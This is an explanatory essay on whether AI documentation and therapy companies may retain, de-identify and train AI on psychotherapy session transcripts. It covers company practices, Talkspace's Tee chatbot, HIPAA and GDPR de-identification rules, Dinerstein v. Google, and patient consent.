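# Consent and Contextual Integrity in Training Mental Health AI on Therapy Sessions

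## How a therapy session becomes material for AI

Psychotherapy used to leave little writing behind. After a session, the therapist wrote a progress note, a short clinical summary that goes into the patient's record. Some therapists also kept their own notes on the session, separate from that record. Under US law, these are called psychotherapy notes and have special protection. Word-for-word records existed mainly where trainees taped sessions for their supervisors or researchers taped them for studies.

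A documentation tool, also called an AI scribe, records a therapy session, produces a session transcript (the word-for-word text of what patient and therapist said), and drafts a progress note for the therapist to check. Online therapy platforms hold similar text because many of their patients type to their therapists.

A company that holds session transcripts can use them to build or improve AI products, which may include companion systems (chatbots for continuing emotional support or mental health conversation). This is a secondary use, meaning a use of health information for a purpose other than the care for which the patient gave it. People disagree about whether it respects the confidence in which patients spoke. Some think removing names and other identifying details is enough. Others want the patient's agreement, or a use that fits the norms of therapy, and some would keep private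 sessions out of AI altogether. Still others think it wrong to leave sessions unused when they could help other patients. Public discussion tends not to distinguish between what companies have done, what their terms would allow them to do, and what therapists fear they are doing.

It is unclear how many therapists use documentation tools. In Michigan Public's *Therapists are using AI to take notes* (2026), the NPR reporter Windsor Johnston wrote that a growing number do, but gave no count. She put the usual price at $19 to $99 a month. The tools appeal to therapists because they save time. One therapist told Johnston that a note now took two minutes instead of 15 to 20, though that therapist is also a consultant for Berries, which makes the tool she uses.

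The most reliable figures on therapists' use of AI documentation tools come from a single company. In *AI-Powered Documentation for Mental Health Providers*, McCrudden, Swirbul and colleagues, who all work at the online therapy platform Talkspace, studied its documentation tool, Smart Notes. Over nearly a year, 162 full-time and 1,366 contract therapists used it to produce more than 286,000 notes. In an average week after the full launch, 94% of the full-time therapists and 72% of the contractors used it. Those percentages count only therapists who stayed with Talkspace through the study period, and Talkspace had built the tool into the software they already worked in, so they are a poor guide to use among therapists in private practice who have to buy a tool themselves. ClearHealthCosts (2026) reported that SimplePractice, which sells scheduling, billing and record-keeping software, has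 250,000 therapists as users, but that figure covers all of the company's services, not only its documentation tool.

### From the microphone to the signed note

When a therapist turns on Note Taker, SimplePractice's documentation tool, it captures sound from the video call or, for an in-person session, from a device in the room. SimplePractice transcribes the audio and immediately deletes it, according to the company's *Transcript retention FAQs*. Headway, which handles insurance and billing for a network of therapists, transcribes in real time and keeps no recording, according to *Scribe*, the help page for its tool of that name. Upheal (2023), another maker of documentation tools, deletes audio by default, though a therapist may keep it with the client's explicit consent, for instance for supervision. Deleting the audio removes the patient's voice, which can identify a person by itself,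 but the transcript still contains every word.

The company now stores the transcript on its own systems or on storage rented from a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services. The transcript still contains the names, dates and places mentioned in the session. At this stage the company holds it as the therapist's contractor under HIPAA, the US law that governs how health providers, insurers and their contractors use patient information. SimplePractice lets the therapist read the transcript for up to seven days or until the note is final, whichever comes first. A therapist who does not finalize the note within seven days loses both the transcript and the draft and has to write the note without them. Headway keeps the full transcript for about 30 days, during which a small group of trained employees may compare it with the note the therapist submitted. If they find a quality concern, the company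 may keep the transcript longer. As of 2023, Upheal let therapists keep a transcript for as long as they used the app, and the company said that its staff had no access unless the therapist asked for help and agreed to the access.

A language model then drafts the note, and another company usually owns the model. SimplePractice and Headway both use models from Anthropic, in SimplePractice's case through Amazon's Bedrock service. Upheal named Microsoft Azure as a supplier in 2023, and Talkspace uses OpenAI's technology through Azure. SimplePractice, Headway and Upheal all say that their suppliers are not allowed to train on the text, and McCrudden and colleagues report that Azure retained none of Talkspace's. Talkspace also runs redaction software before it sends anything out, so the supplier should receive text without names. If these arrangements hold, a patient has little reason to fear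 that the supplier will train its next general-purpose chatbot on the session. The limits on suppliers don't cover what the company that sends them the text does with its own copy.

The therapist corrects and signs the draft, which then becomes the progress note in the patient's record. This review matters because drafts can contain made-up details. ClearHealthCosts reported that AI notes from Alma, another practice-management company, had mentioned suicidal thoughts or sexual abuse that nobody had raised in the session; Alma said it was working on the problem. Talkspace's software requires therapists to edit a note before submitting it, but only one edit is needed, and the submitted notes matched the AI drafts by 93% on average.

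Errors of this kind also give companies a legitimate reason to keep transcripts, because nobody can tell from a note alone that it includes something the patient never said.

### Deletion, or a de-identified copy

Once the therapist has signed the note, the transcript is no longer needed for the patient's care. The company can delete it or keep a de-identified copy, with details removed or altered so that the law no longer treats the record as being about a known person. SimplePractice uses Safe Harbor, the HIPAA method that removes 18 listed kinds of identifier, including names, dates and phone numbers. In SimplePractice's invented example, a patient named Jane Doe reports anxiety that began when she moved to an apartment at a certain street address, and mentions that her psychiatrist prescribed Prozac. The de-identified version replaces her name, the psychiatrist's name, the dates and the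 address with numbered placeholders, but keeps the anxiety, the move and the Prozac. A similar example from Headway removes an ex-partner's name and a mother's home town but keeps the breakup, bad sleep and the mother's visit. Without the content that remains in these examples, a transcript would be useless for improving clinical notes.

SimplePractice adds a step it calls de-coupling, which cuts the link between the transcript and the client, therapist, practice and appointment it came from. The text then joins a common pool in which, the company says, nobody can search for a particular session. SimplePractice presents this as protection against subpoenas, among other things, because it would have no way to find a given patient's transcript. For the same reason, it cannot delete one on request. Upheal promised in 2023 to delete a client's de-identified data at any time if the client withdrew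 consent. To keep that promise, it must retain some way of telling which data came from whom, so it cannot also offer the protection of de-coupling.

Until the transcript is de-identified, the company holds it on the therapist's behalf. The company then holds the de-identified copy for its own purposes, and at SimplePractice neither the therapist nor the patient can look up what happened to that copy.

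### Product improvement and training

Companies speak of using transcripts to "improve" their AI, and the word covers two quite different operations.

In product improvement, staff use transcripts to test a tool and revise its instructions without changing the model's parameters. To develop Smart Notes, for example, the Talkspace team wrote a prompt, the set of instructions sent to the model with the session text, and compared the resulting drafts with the notes therapists finally submitted. They measured the similarity with the Dice-Sørensen coefficient, which is twice the number of elements two texts share, divided by the total number of elements in both. Identical texts score 1, and texts with nothing in common score 0. The team considered anything under 90% low and kept rewriting the prompt until the average stayed consistently above that. As McCrudden and colleagues describe it, the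 procedure changed only the prompt, not OpenAI's model.

Training changes a language model's parameters, the very large collection of numbers it uses to predict what comes next in a text. Engineers repeatedly feed in text, measure the error in the model's predictions, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce it. Pre-training does this from scratch on an enormous body of general text. Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model, typically on a smaller and more specialized body of text. Fine-tuning on therapy sessions makes the model reply more like a therapist. In reinforcement learning, engineers adjust the parameters according to a score, based for example on how users reacted, rather than training the model to imitate a text.

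Patients have reason to care whether a company uses their transcripts to revise a prompt or to train a model. If the company has only revised a prompt, and the prompt quotes none of the transcripts, it can delete them and nothing from the session will remain in the product. Training can leave traces of the session in the model's parameters even after the company deletes the transcripts.

But a company could keep a promise not to train a model on therapy sessions and still use them to build a companion system. It could write a long set of instructions for another company's model and refine them against thousands of session transcripts. A company that wants to reassure therapists therefore has to deny, as SimplePractice does, both that it trains a model on their sessions and that it is building an automated therapist by other means.

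### What the makers of documentation tools do

SimplePractice began keeping de-identified transcripts on June 17, 2026. Retention is on by default for therapists who turn on Note Taker from that date, but they can switch it off for all their clients, one client or a single session. For therapists who already used the tool, retention is off unless they switch it on. Note Taker works the same with retention on or off, and the company pays nothing for the transcripts. It says that a limited number of authorized staff use them to evaluate Note Taker and revise its prompts, and that this work will also benefit its other AI features, including those in Care Aide, an add-on that helps therapists prepare for sessions. In July it told ClearHealthCosts that "No AI system learns directly from session content" and that no transcript data goes into any product designed to deliver therapy.

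Therapists still objected. The Psychotherapy Action Network, an advocacy group, warned that corporations are likely to view confidential disclosures as a source of profit, and some clinicians feared that their work would end up in automated therapy. No evidence has emerged that SimplePractice is doing this. The worry applies more to what the company might do later. It has promised never to sell transcript content and to use it only to improve its AI features, but its denials about training and about an AI therapist are worded in the present tense. Training a model to write better notes would also count as improving an AI feature, and because nobody can withdraw a transcript from the pool, the transcripts would still be there if the policy changed.

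At Headway, the therapist's setting determines whether a de-identified copy is kept beyond the 30 days. The company lists a wider range of uses than SimplePractice does: making notes more accurate, extending Scribe to couples and group therapy, matching clients with suitable therapists, and developing features such as session summaries. The list also includes "fine-tuning Scribe's generated note drafts", which might mean training a model or simply improving the drafts. Headway does state that transcripts are "Not used to train any AI model", but it says this when describing its arrangement with Anthropic, so the assurance may not cover Headway's own use of the de-identified copies. It is also unclear what happens to earlier material when a therapist opts out. Headway says in one place only that it will stop keeping later transcripts, and in another that it will also delete earlier ones tied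 to the therapist.

As of November 2023, Upheal kept session data for its own purposes only if the client had opted in. It then stored the de-identified transcript for one year and datasets derived from it for five. The stated purpose was "AI and product improvements", which could include training. Berries' co-chief executive told Michigan Public that the company does not use therapy content to train its models, though it does store transcripts on servers in the United States.

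Other companies' terms give them far more freedom. Jacobin's *Your Therapist's Notes Could Become Fodder For AI* reported in September 2025 that some makers of note-taking software had terms allowing them to sell patients' therapy records and use them to train other AI applications. Such terms are good evidence of what a company wanted to be free to do, but they don't show that anyone has trained a model. Therapists have reason to read them before signing up.

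### Talkspace and its chatbot Tee

Talkspace began offering therapy by text message in 2012, and pioneered the practice. Because it provides the therapy itself, it does not need a documentation tool to obtain its patients' words.

Talkspace has used therapy transcripts to train AI for years. HIT Consultant (2023) reported that the company and researchers at NYU Grossman School of Medicine had trained a model to detect messages that suggest a risk of suicide, using anonymized transcripts from clients who had consented. By August 2025, Talkspace had retrained the model on newer data and reported 92% accuracy, up from 83%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Talkspace boosts AI investments, plans to build out behavioral health LLMs*. The model scans messages and alerts the patient's therapist, but does not converse with anyone. It benefits people in the same kind of care as those whose messages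 trained it.

In August 2025 Talkspace's chief executive, Jon Cohen, told investors that the company was building language models for mental health from its own de-identified clinical data, which cover millions of therapeutic interactions over 12 years. Behavioral Health Business' *Talkspace Has Big Plans for Its LLMs* (2025) reported that the company was open to licensing the models to other organizations. In February 2026, on the call recorded in Talkspace's *Q4 2025 Earnings* (2026), Cohen described the model behind its upcoming chatbot as "trained and fine-tuned on Talkspace's massive mental health data set". In March he told an analyst on a podcast from the investment bank TD Cowen (2026) that it was a mental health model "on top of other LLMs", so Talkspace seems to have fine-tuned existing models rather than pre-trained its own. The chatbot, Tee, went on sale in June 2026, for adults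 only, at $19.99 a month after a free week.

Published figures for this data measure different things. Proof News' *Woman’s Talkspace therapy app sessions exposed in court* quotes Cohen telling a 2025 investment conference that Talkspace had compiled "8 billion words, 140 million messages, 6.2 million assessments", which is all the data the company holds. A U.S. Chamber of Commerce profile says Talkspace built Tee on about 450 million pieces of therapy-related data, such as diagnoses, interventions, treatment goals and appointment notes, and describes the data as anonymized and shared with users' consent. None of these figures is a count of patients or sessions, and they don't show how much of Tee's training material was conversation between patients and therapists and how much was clinical paperwork. Proof News treated the conversations as central, but Cohen's phrase "data set" could refer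 to either.

Eight billion words is also modest for a language model. Base models are usually trained on at least trillions of tokens, which are short words or parts of words, according to Tech Brew's *This well-funded chatbot wants to be your therapist* (2025). Everything Talkspace holds would come to roughly one percent of a trillion tokens. A company with that much text can fine-tune a model very thoroughly but would struggle to pre-train a competitive one, which is consistent with what Cohen said in March.

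Talkspace has described Tee's origins differently to different audiences. It told investors about the data set. In the launch release, Talkspace (2026) called Tee a fine-tuned language model developed by mental health experts and did not describe the data. In *A private place to talk about anything, at any time*, it tells consumers that Tee was "Trained on science-backed therapy skills". A former patient who read that would have no reason to think that patients' records were involved.

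Talkspace discloses in its privacy policy that it may use chat, audio and video communication to "develop new products", as Proof News noted in its report on a patient whose messages to her therapist came out in a lawsuit. Talkspace's *Privacy Policy* (2026) for Tee, dated May 14, also allowed the company to use transcripts of conversations with Tee to build, modify and develop new products. The *Tee Privacy Policy* (2026), which replaced it on November 10, prohibits the outside suppliers Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic from training their own models on users' information, but that prohibition does not apply to Talkspace.

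Universal Health Services (UHS), a hospital company with several hundred behavioral health facilities, agreed in March 2026 to buy Talkspace for $835 million and completed the purchase on August 17 (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *‘Ultimately it’s going to be a great financial decision’*). Under the November policy, Tee remains a service of Talkspace, LLC, which runs it through a subsidiary called Sentia AI. Before the sale closed, Cohen told the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that he expected referrals from UHS and a large population of patients who might use Tee. UHS's chief executive, Marc Miller, also spoke of reaching more patients (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *‘A game changer’*). Neither man mentioned combining the two companies' patient records in these remarks, but the May policy listed an acquiring company among the parties to whom Talkspace might disclose Tee users' personal data.

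### Ash, and an offer of $50

Slingshot AI, a startup with $93 million in funding, released a chatbot called Ash in July 2025. *Slingshot Launches Ash, the First AI Designed for Therapy*, the company's press release, describes three phases of training. The company pre-trained the model on a behavioral health dataset that it calls one of the largest ever assembled, its clinical team fine-tuned the model, and reinforcement learning now adapts Ash to signals from users' conversations. Derrick Hull, who leads clinical research there, spoke of "training on real therapeutic interactions", but the release does not identify the source of those interactions.

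Tech Brew reported that the therapy data came from partner organizations, which the article does not name, and made up about 1% of the base model's text. One percent of several trillion tokens is tens of billions, more than Talkspace's entire holdings after 13 years of messaging. If the figure is right, either a very large number of sessions went into Ash or the dataset includes a lot of other material. Outsiders cannot tell which from Slingshot's statements. The partners could be clinics, therapy platforms, research archives or makers of documentation tools, and what the patients had agreed to is also unclear.

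In WHYY's *The future of AI-powered therapy is here and mostly unregulated*, Jessica Jackson, a psychologist who chairs the American Psychological Association's Mental Health Technology Committee, described a website that was paying people in therapy $50, through Venmo or PayPal, for 45 minutes of clear audio from their sessions. The site's owners did not identify themselves and had kept their domain registration private. Jackson said clients were recording sessions without telling their therapists and getting paid for the uploads.

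She and her colleagues guessed that the buyer was training a large language model, though nobody seemed to know who the buyer was. The guess is sensible, since few other buyers would want audio of that length and quality from strangers. She did not object to recording itself. In graduate school she had taped sessions with clients' consent, under specific conditions about who would hear them. The website set no such conditions. It also reversed the usual roles, because the patient chose to hand over the session and the therapist, whose words were also on the recording, knew nothing about it.

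### From documentation tools to companion systems

There is currently no public evidence that transcripts from a documentation tool have been used to train a companion system. No maker of such a tool has reported doing so, and SimplePractice and Berries deny training on session content at all. The clearest documented case, Tee, involves a therapy platform and its own patients' data. Therapists who suspect that transcripts are used this way are inferring it from companies' terms and incentives. Their caution is reasonable, especially since companies seldom publish their training data and outsiders would have trouble detecting the practice.

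Two cases come close enough to keep the question open. Slingshot's partners might include a documentation company, and Talkspace makes a documentation tool, Smart Notes, as well as running a platform. In the study by McCrudden and colleagues, Smart Notes accounted for 72% of the progress notes submitted by full-time therapists and 62% of those submitted by contractors. Appointment notes are among the data that went into Tee, so some notes drafted by the tool may well have been included, though this is an inference and concerns only notes, not transcripts. The same study mentions that "model development" drew on de-identified therapy transcripts but doesn't indicate that the model was Tee.

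The cases sort as follows. The entries for training and retention rest on the companies' own statements or on press accounts of them.

| Standing | Case | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Documented training | Talkspace: suicide-risk model, and Tee, from its platform's data | HIT Consultant; Cohen's remarks to investors in Talkspace's earnings call |
| Documented training, origin of data unknown | Slingshot AI: Ash | Slingshot AI; Tech Brew |
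| Documented retention of de-identified transcripts | SimplePractice, by default for new users; Headway, by the therapist's setting; Upheal, if the client opted in (2023) | SimplePractice; Headway; Upheal |
| Permission in the terms | Some note-taking software: sale of records and training of other AI; Tee: new products from users' conversations (May 2026) | Jacobin; Talkspace |
| Suspicion | The $50 recordings trained a chatbot; documentation tools are gathering material for automated therapists | Jackson's assumption in WHYY; therapists' concerns in ClearHealthCosts |

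## The view that de-identified transcripts may be used without asking

The argument for using de-identified transcripts without asking is that confidentiality exists to keep other people from finding out what a patient has told her therapist. If a company removes everything that could link a transcript to her, a reader may learn that somebody became anxious after moving house without learning anything about her. Her therapist has still kept her secret, so asking her permission would not protect it any further.

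Using the transcripts can help patients. SimplePractice gives the example of the word "pain", which its tool might at first treat as negative, although a patient who has begun to talk about pain may be making progress. When staff correct such mistakes, they improve the notes of every patient whose therapist uses the tool, including the patients whose transcripts revealed the mistakes.

Asking each patient would also have two drawbacks. Therapists would have to explain the arrangement, probably in time the patient is paying for, and the patients who agreed might not be typical. Someone in a custody dispute, or someone whose illness makes her suspicious of recording, may be more likely to refuse. A tool developed without such patients' sessions could write worse notes about people like them. Skewed data is the more serious problem, because asking need not take much time. SimplePractice already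 offers therapists a single consent form that covers both AI tools and transcript retention.

### What US law permits

HIPAA's privacy rule protects health information if it identifies a person or if there is a reasonable basis to believe it could be used to identify one. The rule applies to health plans, health care clearinghouses, and providers who carry out certain standard transactions electronically, along with their contractors. A therapist who takes only cash and never deals with insurers electronically may therefore fall outside HIPAA.

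According to the US health department's *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012), a contractor such as a documentation company may de-identify records only to the extent that its agreement with the provider allows. The required permission therefore comes from the therapist, who can give it by accepting the company's terms. The patient is not a party to that agreement.

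HIPAA offers two methods of de-identification. Under Safe Harbor, the company must remove 18 kinds of identifier belonging to the patient or to her relatives, employers or household members. These are names; places smaller than a state; dates more specific than a year, and ages over 89; telephone and fax numbers; email, web and IP addresses; Social Security, medical record, health plan, account and license numbers; vehicle and device identifiers; biometric identifiers such as voiceprints; full-face photographs; and any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code. The first three digits of a ZIP code may stay if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover. The company must also have no actual knowledge that someone could use what is left, alone or with other information, to identify the patient.

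Under Expert Determination, someone with knowledge and experience of accepted statistical and scientific methods has to conclude that the risk of identification is "very small". The expert considers whether an anticipated recipient could identify someone from the information, alone or combined with other reasonably available information, and must document the methods and results. The rule sets no numerical threshold for "very small", and experts need no particular degree or certificate. This looks like the better method for therapy transcripts because an expert has to think about what the text reveals, but Safe Harbor is easier to apply to thousands of transcripts with software.

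HHS reads the "actual knowledge" condition narrowly, as "clear and direct knowledge" that the remaining information could identify someone. A hospital has such knowledge if it is aware that a record describes the patient as a former president of the state university, or mentions a multiple birth so unusual that the press covered it. A hospital does not have such knowledge merely because its staff have read studies in which researchers re-identified similar records. HHS wanted Safe Harbor to be simple, and did not expect providers to assume that every recipient has a researcher's skills.

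Therapy fits this scheme awkwardly because the identifying details are scattered through a conversation. HHS requires companies to remove a listed identifier from free text wherever it is recognizable as one. But a company may leave "Newark, NJ" in a patient's intake notes if it stands alone and nobody can tell whether it is her address or the site of a car accident. Patients also talk about friends, former partners and colleagues. Safe Harbor does not require a company to remove these people's names unless they are the patient's relatives, employers or household members, or the company knows that a name would identify the patient.

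HHS warns that a narrative of a patient's history or lifestyle may make the patient easy to identify. SimplePractice (2026) accepts that life events or specific disclosures in a transcript might identify someone, and lists removing "unique stories" among the steps it takes beyond HIPAA. HIPAA may already require that step, since the last of the 18 kinds of identifier that must be removed includes any unique characteristic that could identify the patient.

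Once a transcript passes either test, the privacy rule no longer applies to it. HIPAA then allows the company to use, share or sell it without telling anyone, and does not require a buyer to promise not to identify the patients. SimplePractice has promised never to sell transcripts, but HIPAA does not require it to. HHS acknowledges that some risk of identification remains. If a provider or its contractor identifies a patient, the record becomes protected again, but this safeguard does not cover a buyer that is neither.

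### Whether a transcript counts as psychotherapy notes

Psychotherapy notes have stronger protection. A provider needs the patient's authorization for almost any use or disclosure of them. The main exceptions allow the therapist who wrote the notes to use them in treatment, students and practitioners to learn from them under supervision, and a provider to defend itself if the patient sues. The American Psychiatric Association explains that an insurer auditing payments may see the rest of a patient's record but not these notes, and that Medicare cannot deny a claim because the therapist did not provide them. A therapist can therefore write down what a patient said without expecting an insurer to read it.

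If a session transcript counted as psychotherapy notes, HIPAA would give much less support to using it without asking. The definition, reproduced in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, covers notes "recorded (in any medium)" by a mental health professional that document or analyze the conversation in a counseling session and are kept separate from the rest of the patient's record. It excludes medication prescription and monitoring, session times, the type and frequency of treatment, and test results. It also excludes summaries of matters such as diagnosis, symptoms and progress. *Are the Notes "Psychotherapy Notes" Under HIPAA?* (2024), a flowchart from the law firm Lathrop GPM, lists all the topics of these excluded summaries.

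A transcript clearly documents the conversation, and the medium does not matter. It is less clear that a mental health professional recorded it. A therapist who turns on a documentation tool could argue that she made the recording, as she would have with a tape recorder, but the company's software produces the text and she may never read it. Whether the transcript is separate from the record depends on how the company stores it. At SimplePractice, the therapist opens it from the progress note for that appointment, which weakens the claim that it is separate. The exclusions would remove some passages, such as a discussion of a Prozac dose, but not a patient's description of her symptoms in her own words, because that is not a summary of them.

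The purpose of the transcript may matter more than any of this. In its *Psychotherapy notes provision* (2002), the American Psychiatric Association read the definition as covering a record made for the professional's own use in treatment. On that reading, most machine-made transcripts don't qualify, because they are made to produce a progress note that insurers can see. SimplePractice seems to agree, since it lists psychotherapy notes among the things transcript retention does not include. A therapist who kept a transcript in a separate file to think about the case would have a much better claim that it qualifies.

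Even a successful claim would help the patient only until the record is de-identified, because the text is then no longer protected health information of any kind. De-identifying a record is a use of it, and the exceptions to the authorization requirement for psychotherapy notes do not mention that use. On a strict reading, the therapist would therefore need the patient's authorization first. Defenders could answer that HIPAA's general permission to de-identify records does not exclude psychotherapy notes.

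### The European test

European law has no equivalent of the list of 18 identifiers. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), information is anonymous only if it does not relate to an identified or identifiable person, and companies must consider all the means someone is reasonably likely to use to identify that person. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which issues guidance on the GDPR, adopted a draft of its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* in July 2026 and invited comments until October 30.

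Stephenson Harwood's *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft, explains that the likelihood of identification must be "insignificant in reality". Companies must weigh the time and cost of identifying someone, the other information available, and the state of technology, including developments they can reasonably foresee. While a US company using Safe Harbor may know of re-identification studies and still rely on it, a European company must take account of the methods in those studies. It also cannot rely on a recipient's lack of interest in identifying anyone, or on a contract alone.

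The EDPB presumes that data are anonymous if they meet three criteria: no unique combination of attributes belongs to a single person, nobody can link a record to the same person's record in another dataset, and nobody can draw a specific and meaningful inference about a person from them. A full session transcript would probably fail the first criterion, since few people share the same life story. The second would also be a problem for a company that still stores the signed progress note from the same session. If the transcript fails any criterion, the company could still treat it as anonymous, but only by showing that identification is unlikely in practice. While the company acts on the therapist's behalf, it must also judge whether the data are anonymous from the therapist's position, and a therapist would often recognize her own patient without the name.

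Anonymizing data is itself a regulated activity in Europe. Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) notes that anonymizing data for a new purpose needs its own legal basis, plus a specific exemption when the data concern health. A company might find a legal basis other than consent, but it should still tell people that it will anonymize their data.

The Court of Justice of the European Union reached a similar conclusion about disclosure in *EDPS v SRB* (2025). The Single Resolution Board, an EU body, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a failed Spanish bank and passed some of them in coded form to the consultancy Deloitte without telling the people who wrote them. The court accepted that coded comments may not be personal data for a recipient that cannot identify who wrote them. But it held that the board's duty to inform people arose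 when it collected their comments, regardless of whether Deloitte could later identify them. The court also described personal opinions as "necessarily closely linked" to the person who holds them, and much of what patients say in therapy is opinion about themselves and others.

These rules may loosen, because the European Commission has proposed a "relative" definition of personal data that could narrow the GDPR's scope. MLex reported that business groups welcomed the idea, while the EDPB urged member states to reject it. Talks were continuing in July 2026, according to the law firm SKW Schwarz (2026).

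### Dinerstein v. Google

The best-known American case on shared records involved a hospital rather than a therapist. In 2017, the University of Chicago Medical Center and Google began using machine learning to predict events such as hospital readmission. The university gave Google the records of all adults it had treated between January 2010 and June 2016. It described the records as de-identified, but they included dates of service and free-text medical notes. Matt Dinerstein, who had stayed in the hospital twice in June 2015, sued on behalf of all the patients. He argued that Google could match the dates with location data from patients' phones, though he did not allege that it had done so.

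In *Dinerstein v. Google* (2020), Judge Rebecca Pallmeyer of the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois had to assume that Dinerstein's factual allegations were true. The records failed to meet Safe Harbor because of their dates alone, and Dinerstein alleged that they had no sound expert determination either. The university had received a perpetual license to use the models Google trained on the records, which appeared to count as payment. HIPAA generally requires patients to authorize the sale of protected information, and the hospital's privacy notice promised to get written permission. The judge concluded that Dinerstein had plausibly alleged an unlawful sale and a breach of contract.

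He still lost. HIPAA gives patients no right to sue, and his contract claim failed because he could not show a financial loss. Pallmeyer rejected his arguments that he had overpaid for his treatment and that the hospital owed him a royalty. She also declined to recognize a claim for breach of medical confidentiality, a claim that courts in some other states allow but Illinois courts had not adopted.

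On appeal in July 2023, the Seventh Circuit went further and held that Dinerstein had no standing to sue in federal court because he was challenging "an event that caused him no harm." Morgan Lewis' *Privacy Class Action Against Google, University of Chicago Medical Center Rejected* (2023) quotes the judges' skepticism about a privacy claim based on "the dissemination of anonymized information". They considered the risk of re-identification hypothetical and pointed out that he had signed a release allowing research.

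The outcome is reassuring for companies that hold transcripts, but it gives little support to the claim that they respect confidentiality. The appeal court found that Dinerstein could not sue, without finding that the hospital had followed HIPAA. A therapy patient would probably meet the same obstacle even if she had never signed a release. If the company had also cut every link between her and her transcript, she could hardly prove that it held one.

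### Whether a use can wrong someone it never identifies

A patient in that position may have been wronged even if she has suffered no harm. Although the district court dismissed Dinerstein's case, Judge Pallmeyer compared an invasion of privacy to trespass, which wrongs a landowner even if the trespasser damages nothing. She wrote that what counted was "the fact that this private right was invaded at all."

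She was discussing records that Dinerstein said were poorly anonymized, so applying the comparison to a well de-identified transcript takes a further argument. The patient spoke to her therapist to get better. One could argue that if a company uses her words to build something she would have refused to help with, such as an automated therapist, it has made a decision that was hers to make, even if it removed her name first.

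Defenders can reply that the comparison assumes what it is supposed to prove. A landowner has a right over the land even if nobody knows who owns it, but it is much less obvious that a patient has a right over words that can no longer be traced to her. Pallmeyer herself found that Dinerstein had not plausibly shown a property right in his health information. Defenders can also point to uses that hardly anyone minds, such as HHS's example of a health plan that reports the average age of its members as 45. The figure comes from individual records, but it would be odd to say the plan had wronged every member by not asking first. Therapists also use what they learned from one patient to help the next.

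This reply is convincing for averages and for a therapist's experience. It is weaker for transcripts because, unlike an average, a transcript contains an hour of one person's own words. The Seventh Circuit's ruling doesn't remove this weakness, since an act can wrong someone even if no federal court would hear the case.

Whether a company may use de-identified transcripts without asking depends heavily on what the therapist promised the patient. Good de-identification is enough to keep a promise that nobody else would learn who had said these things. But if the therapist promised that the conversation would stay between the two of them, passing on the transcript breaks that promise, however thoroughly the company removes the names. A therapist who tells a patient only that their sessions are confidential could mean either.

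## The view that patients must agree first

Some therapists promise confidentiality in writing. In the psychotherapy agreement among SimplePractice's *Default consent form templates*, the therapist promises to keep the content of sessions confidential unless the patient asks in writing for its release to a named person. The exceptions include threats of suicide or violence, suspected abuse and court orders, but not improving a company's software. The therapist also warns that she may consult other professionals about the patient "without using your name". If confidentiality covered only the patient's identity, the therapist would not need to give that warning. A patient who signs this form therefore has good reason to think that her therapist will keep both her words and her identity private.

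The therapist owes the patient a duty of confidentiality, so only the patient can release her from it. She cannot release herself by accepting a company's terms on the patient's behalf.

Respect for autonomy is another reason to ask patients first, since a patient might agree to help make therapists' notes more accurate but refuse to help build a chatbot that competes with her therapist.

### What a valid agreement requires

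Bioethicists usually consider consent valid only if it meets several conditions. Someone must tell the patient what matters to the decision (disclosure), and she must grasp it (understanding). She must be free to refuse (voluntariness). Her agreement must cover what the company does (scope), and she must be able to change her mind (withdrawal).

For transcripts, disclosure means telling the patient that a company will keep a copy after the note is finished, who can read it and for how long, and what it is for. *Best Practices for the Use of Artificial Intelligence by Mental Health Therapists* (2025), nonbinding guidance from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, recommends that therapists explain the risks and what data the tool's provider collects, stores or shares. But therapists may not know these details. In The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental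 health care visits*, Kaiser Permanente therapists described asking patients to consent to Abridge, a documentation tool, when they couldn't explain how long recordings were kept or who had access. Managers had declined to give them details. Kaiser told the reporter that it stores recordings for no more than 14 days and does not use the data to train AI models.

Telling patients how their sessions will be used is easier than making sure they understand. A patient may think "de-identified" means that little of her story remains, when most of it does. SimplePractice and Headway both publish before-and-after examples for therapists, and one of these would teach a patient more than a definition would. She would also need to know whether the company uses her sessions to revise a prompt or to train a model.

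The scope of consent poses a problem specific to therapy, because the patient agrees before she knows what she will say. She may agree to transcription in the first week, when she is talking about sleep, and disclose an affair or childhood abuse months later.

The Utah guidance advises therapists to stop using the tool promptly when a patient withdraws consent, and to warn patients that the provider may continue to store and use data it already has. If the provider has already trained a model on a transcript, deleting the transcript may not undo its effect on the model.

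### Recording, drafting and reuse

Consent forms often combine permissions to record the session, draft the note with AI, and reuse the transcript. A patient could reasonably grant the first two and refuse the third, because only the first two help produce her own note.

In mid-June 2026, SimplePractice's template for AI consent had a single tick box for recording and transcribing sessions to help the therapist with notes. It also stated that transcripts were deleted within seven days and "not used for any other purpose". This is false for any therapist who has transcript retention switched on. The newer form that SimplePractice described to ClearHealthCosts does disclose retention, but a therapist has to adopt it. If a new user of Note Taker leaves retention on, which is the default, and still hands out the old form, her patients will sign a form that rules out what the company is doing.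 Practice managers cannot prevent this centrally, because each therapist controls her own setting.

### What the client decides at Headway and SimplePractice

Headway asks the client directly for consent to transcription. The first time a therapist turns it on for a client, the client sees a prompt saying that the therapist would like to use it for notes and that Headway stores no audio or video. The client can decline, and an on-screen indicator shows whether transcription is on. Once the client agrees, Headway does not ask again for sessions with that therapist.

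The prompt, as Headway describes it, doesn't mention the de-identified copy, so the client will hear about the copy from her therapist, if at all. In Headway's sample script, the therapist says, "I can choose whether a de-identified version" is kept to help improve the tool. This makes clear that the therapist decides, but "improve the tool" is a vague description of uses that include matching clients with therapists and developing new features. Headway's list of points to share with clients includes the deletion of the full transcript after 30 days but not the de-identified copy.

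SimplePractice leaves it to therapists to ask clients for consent. It provides a guide for clients and suggests its retention form for therapists in states that require consent to AI or to recording. Elsewhere it recommends consulting a licensing board or a lawyer. Before it began keeping transcripts, SimplePractice told therapists it would not do so without "a feature that allows you to opt out", where "you" means the therapist. Its contract terms for AI products make therapists the same offer.

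| Decision | Headway | SimplePractice |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to transcribe | Client, asked once for each therapist | Client, if the therapist asks |
| Whether the company keeps a de-identified copy | Therapist | Therapist; on by default for new users |
| What the company uses the copy for | Headway | SimplePractice |
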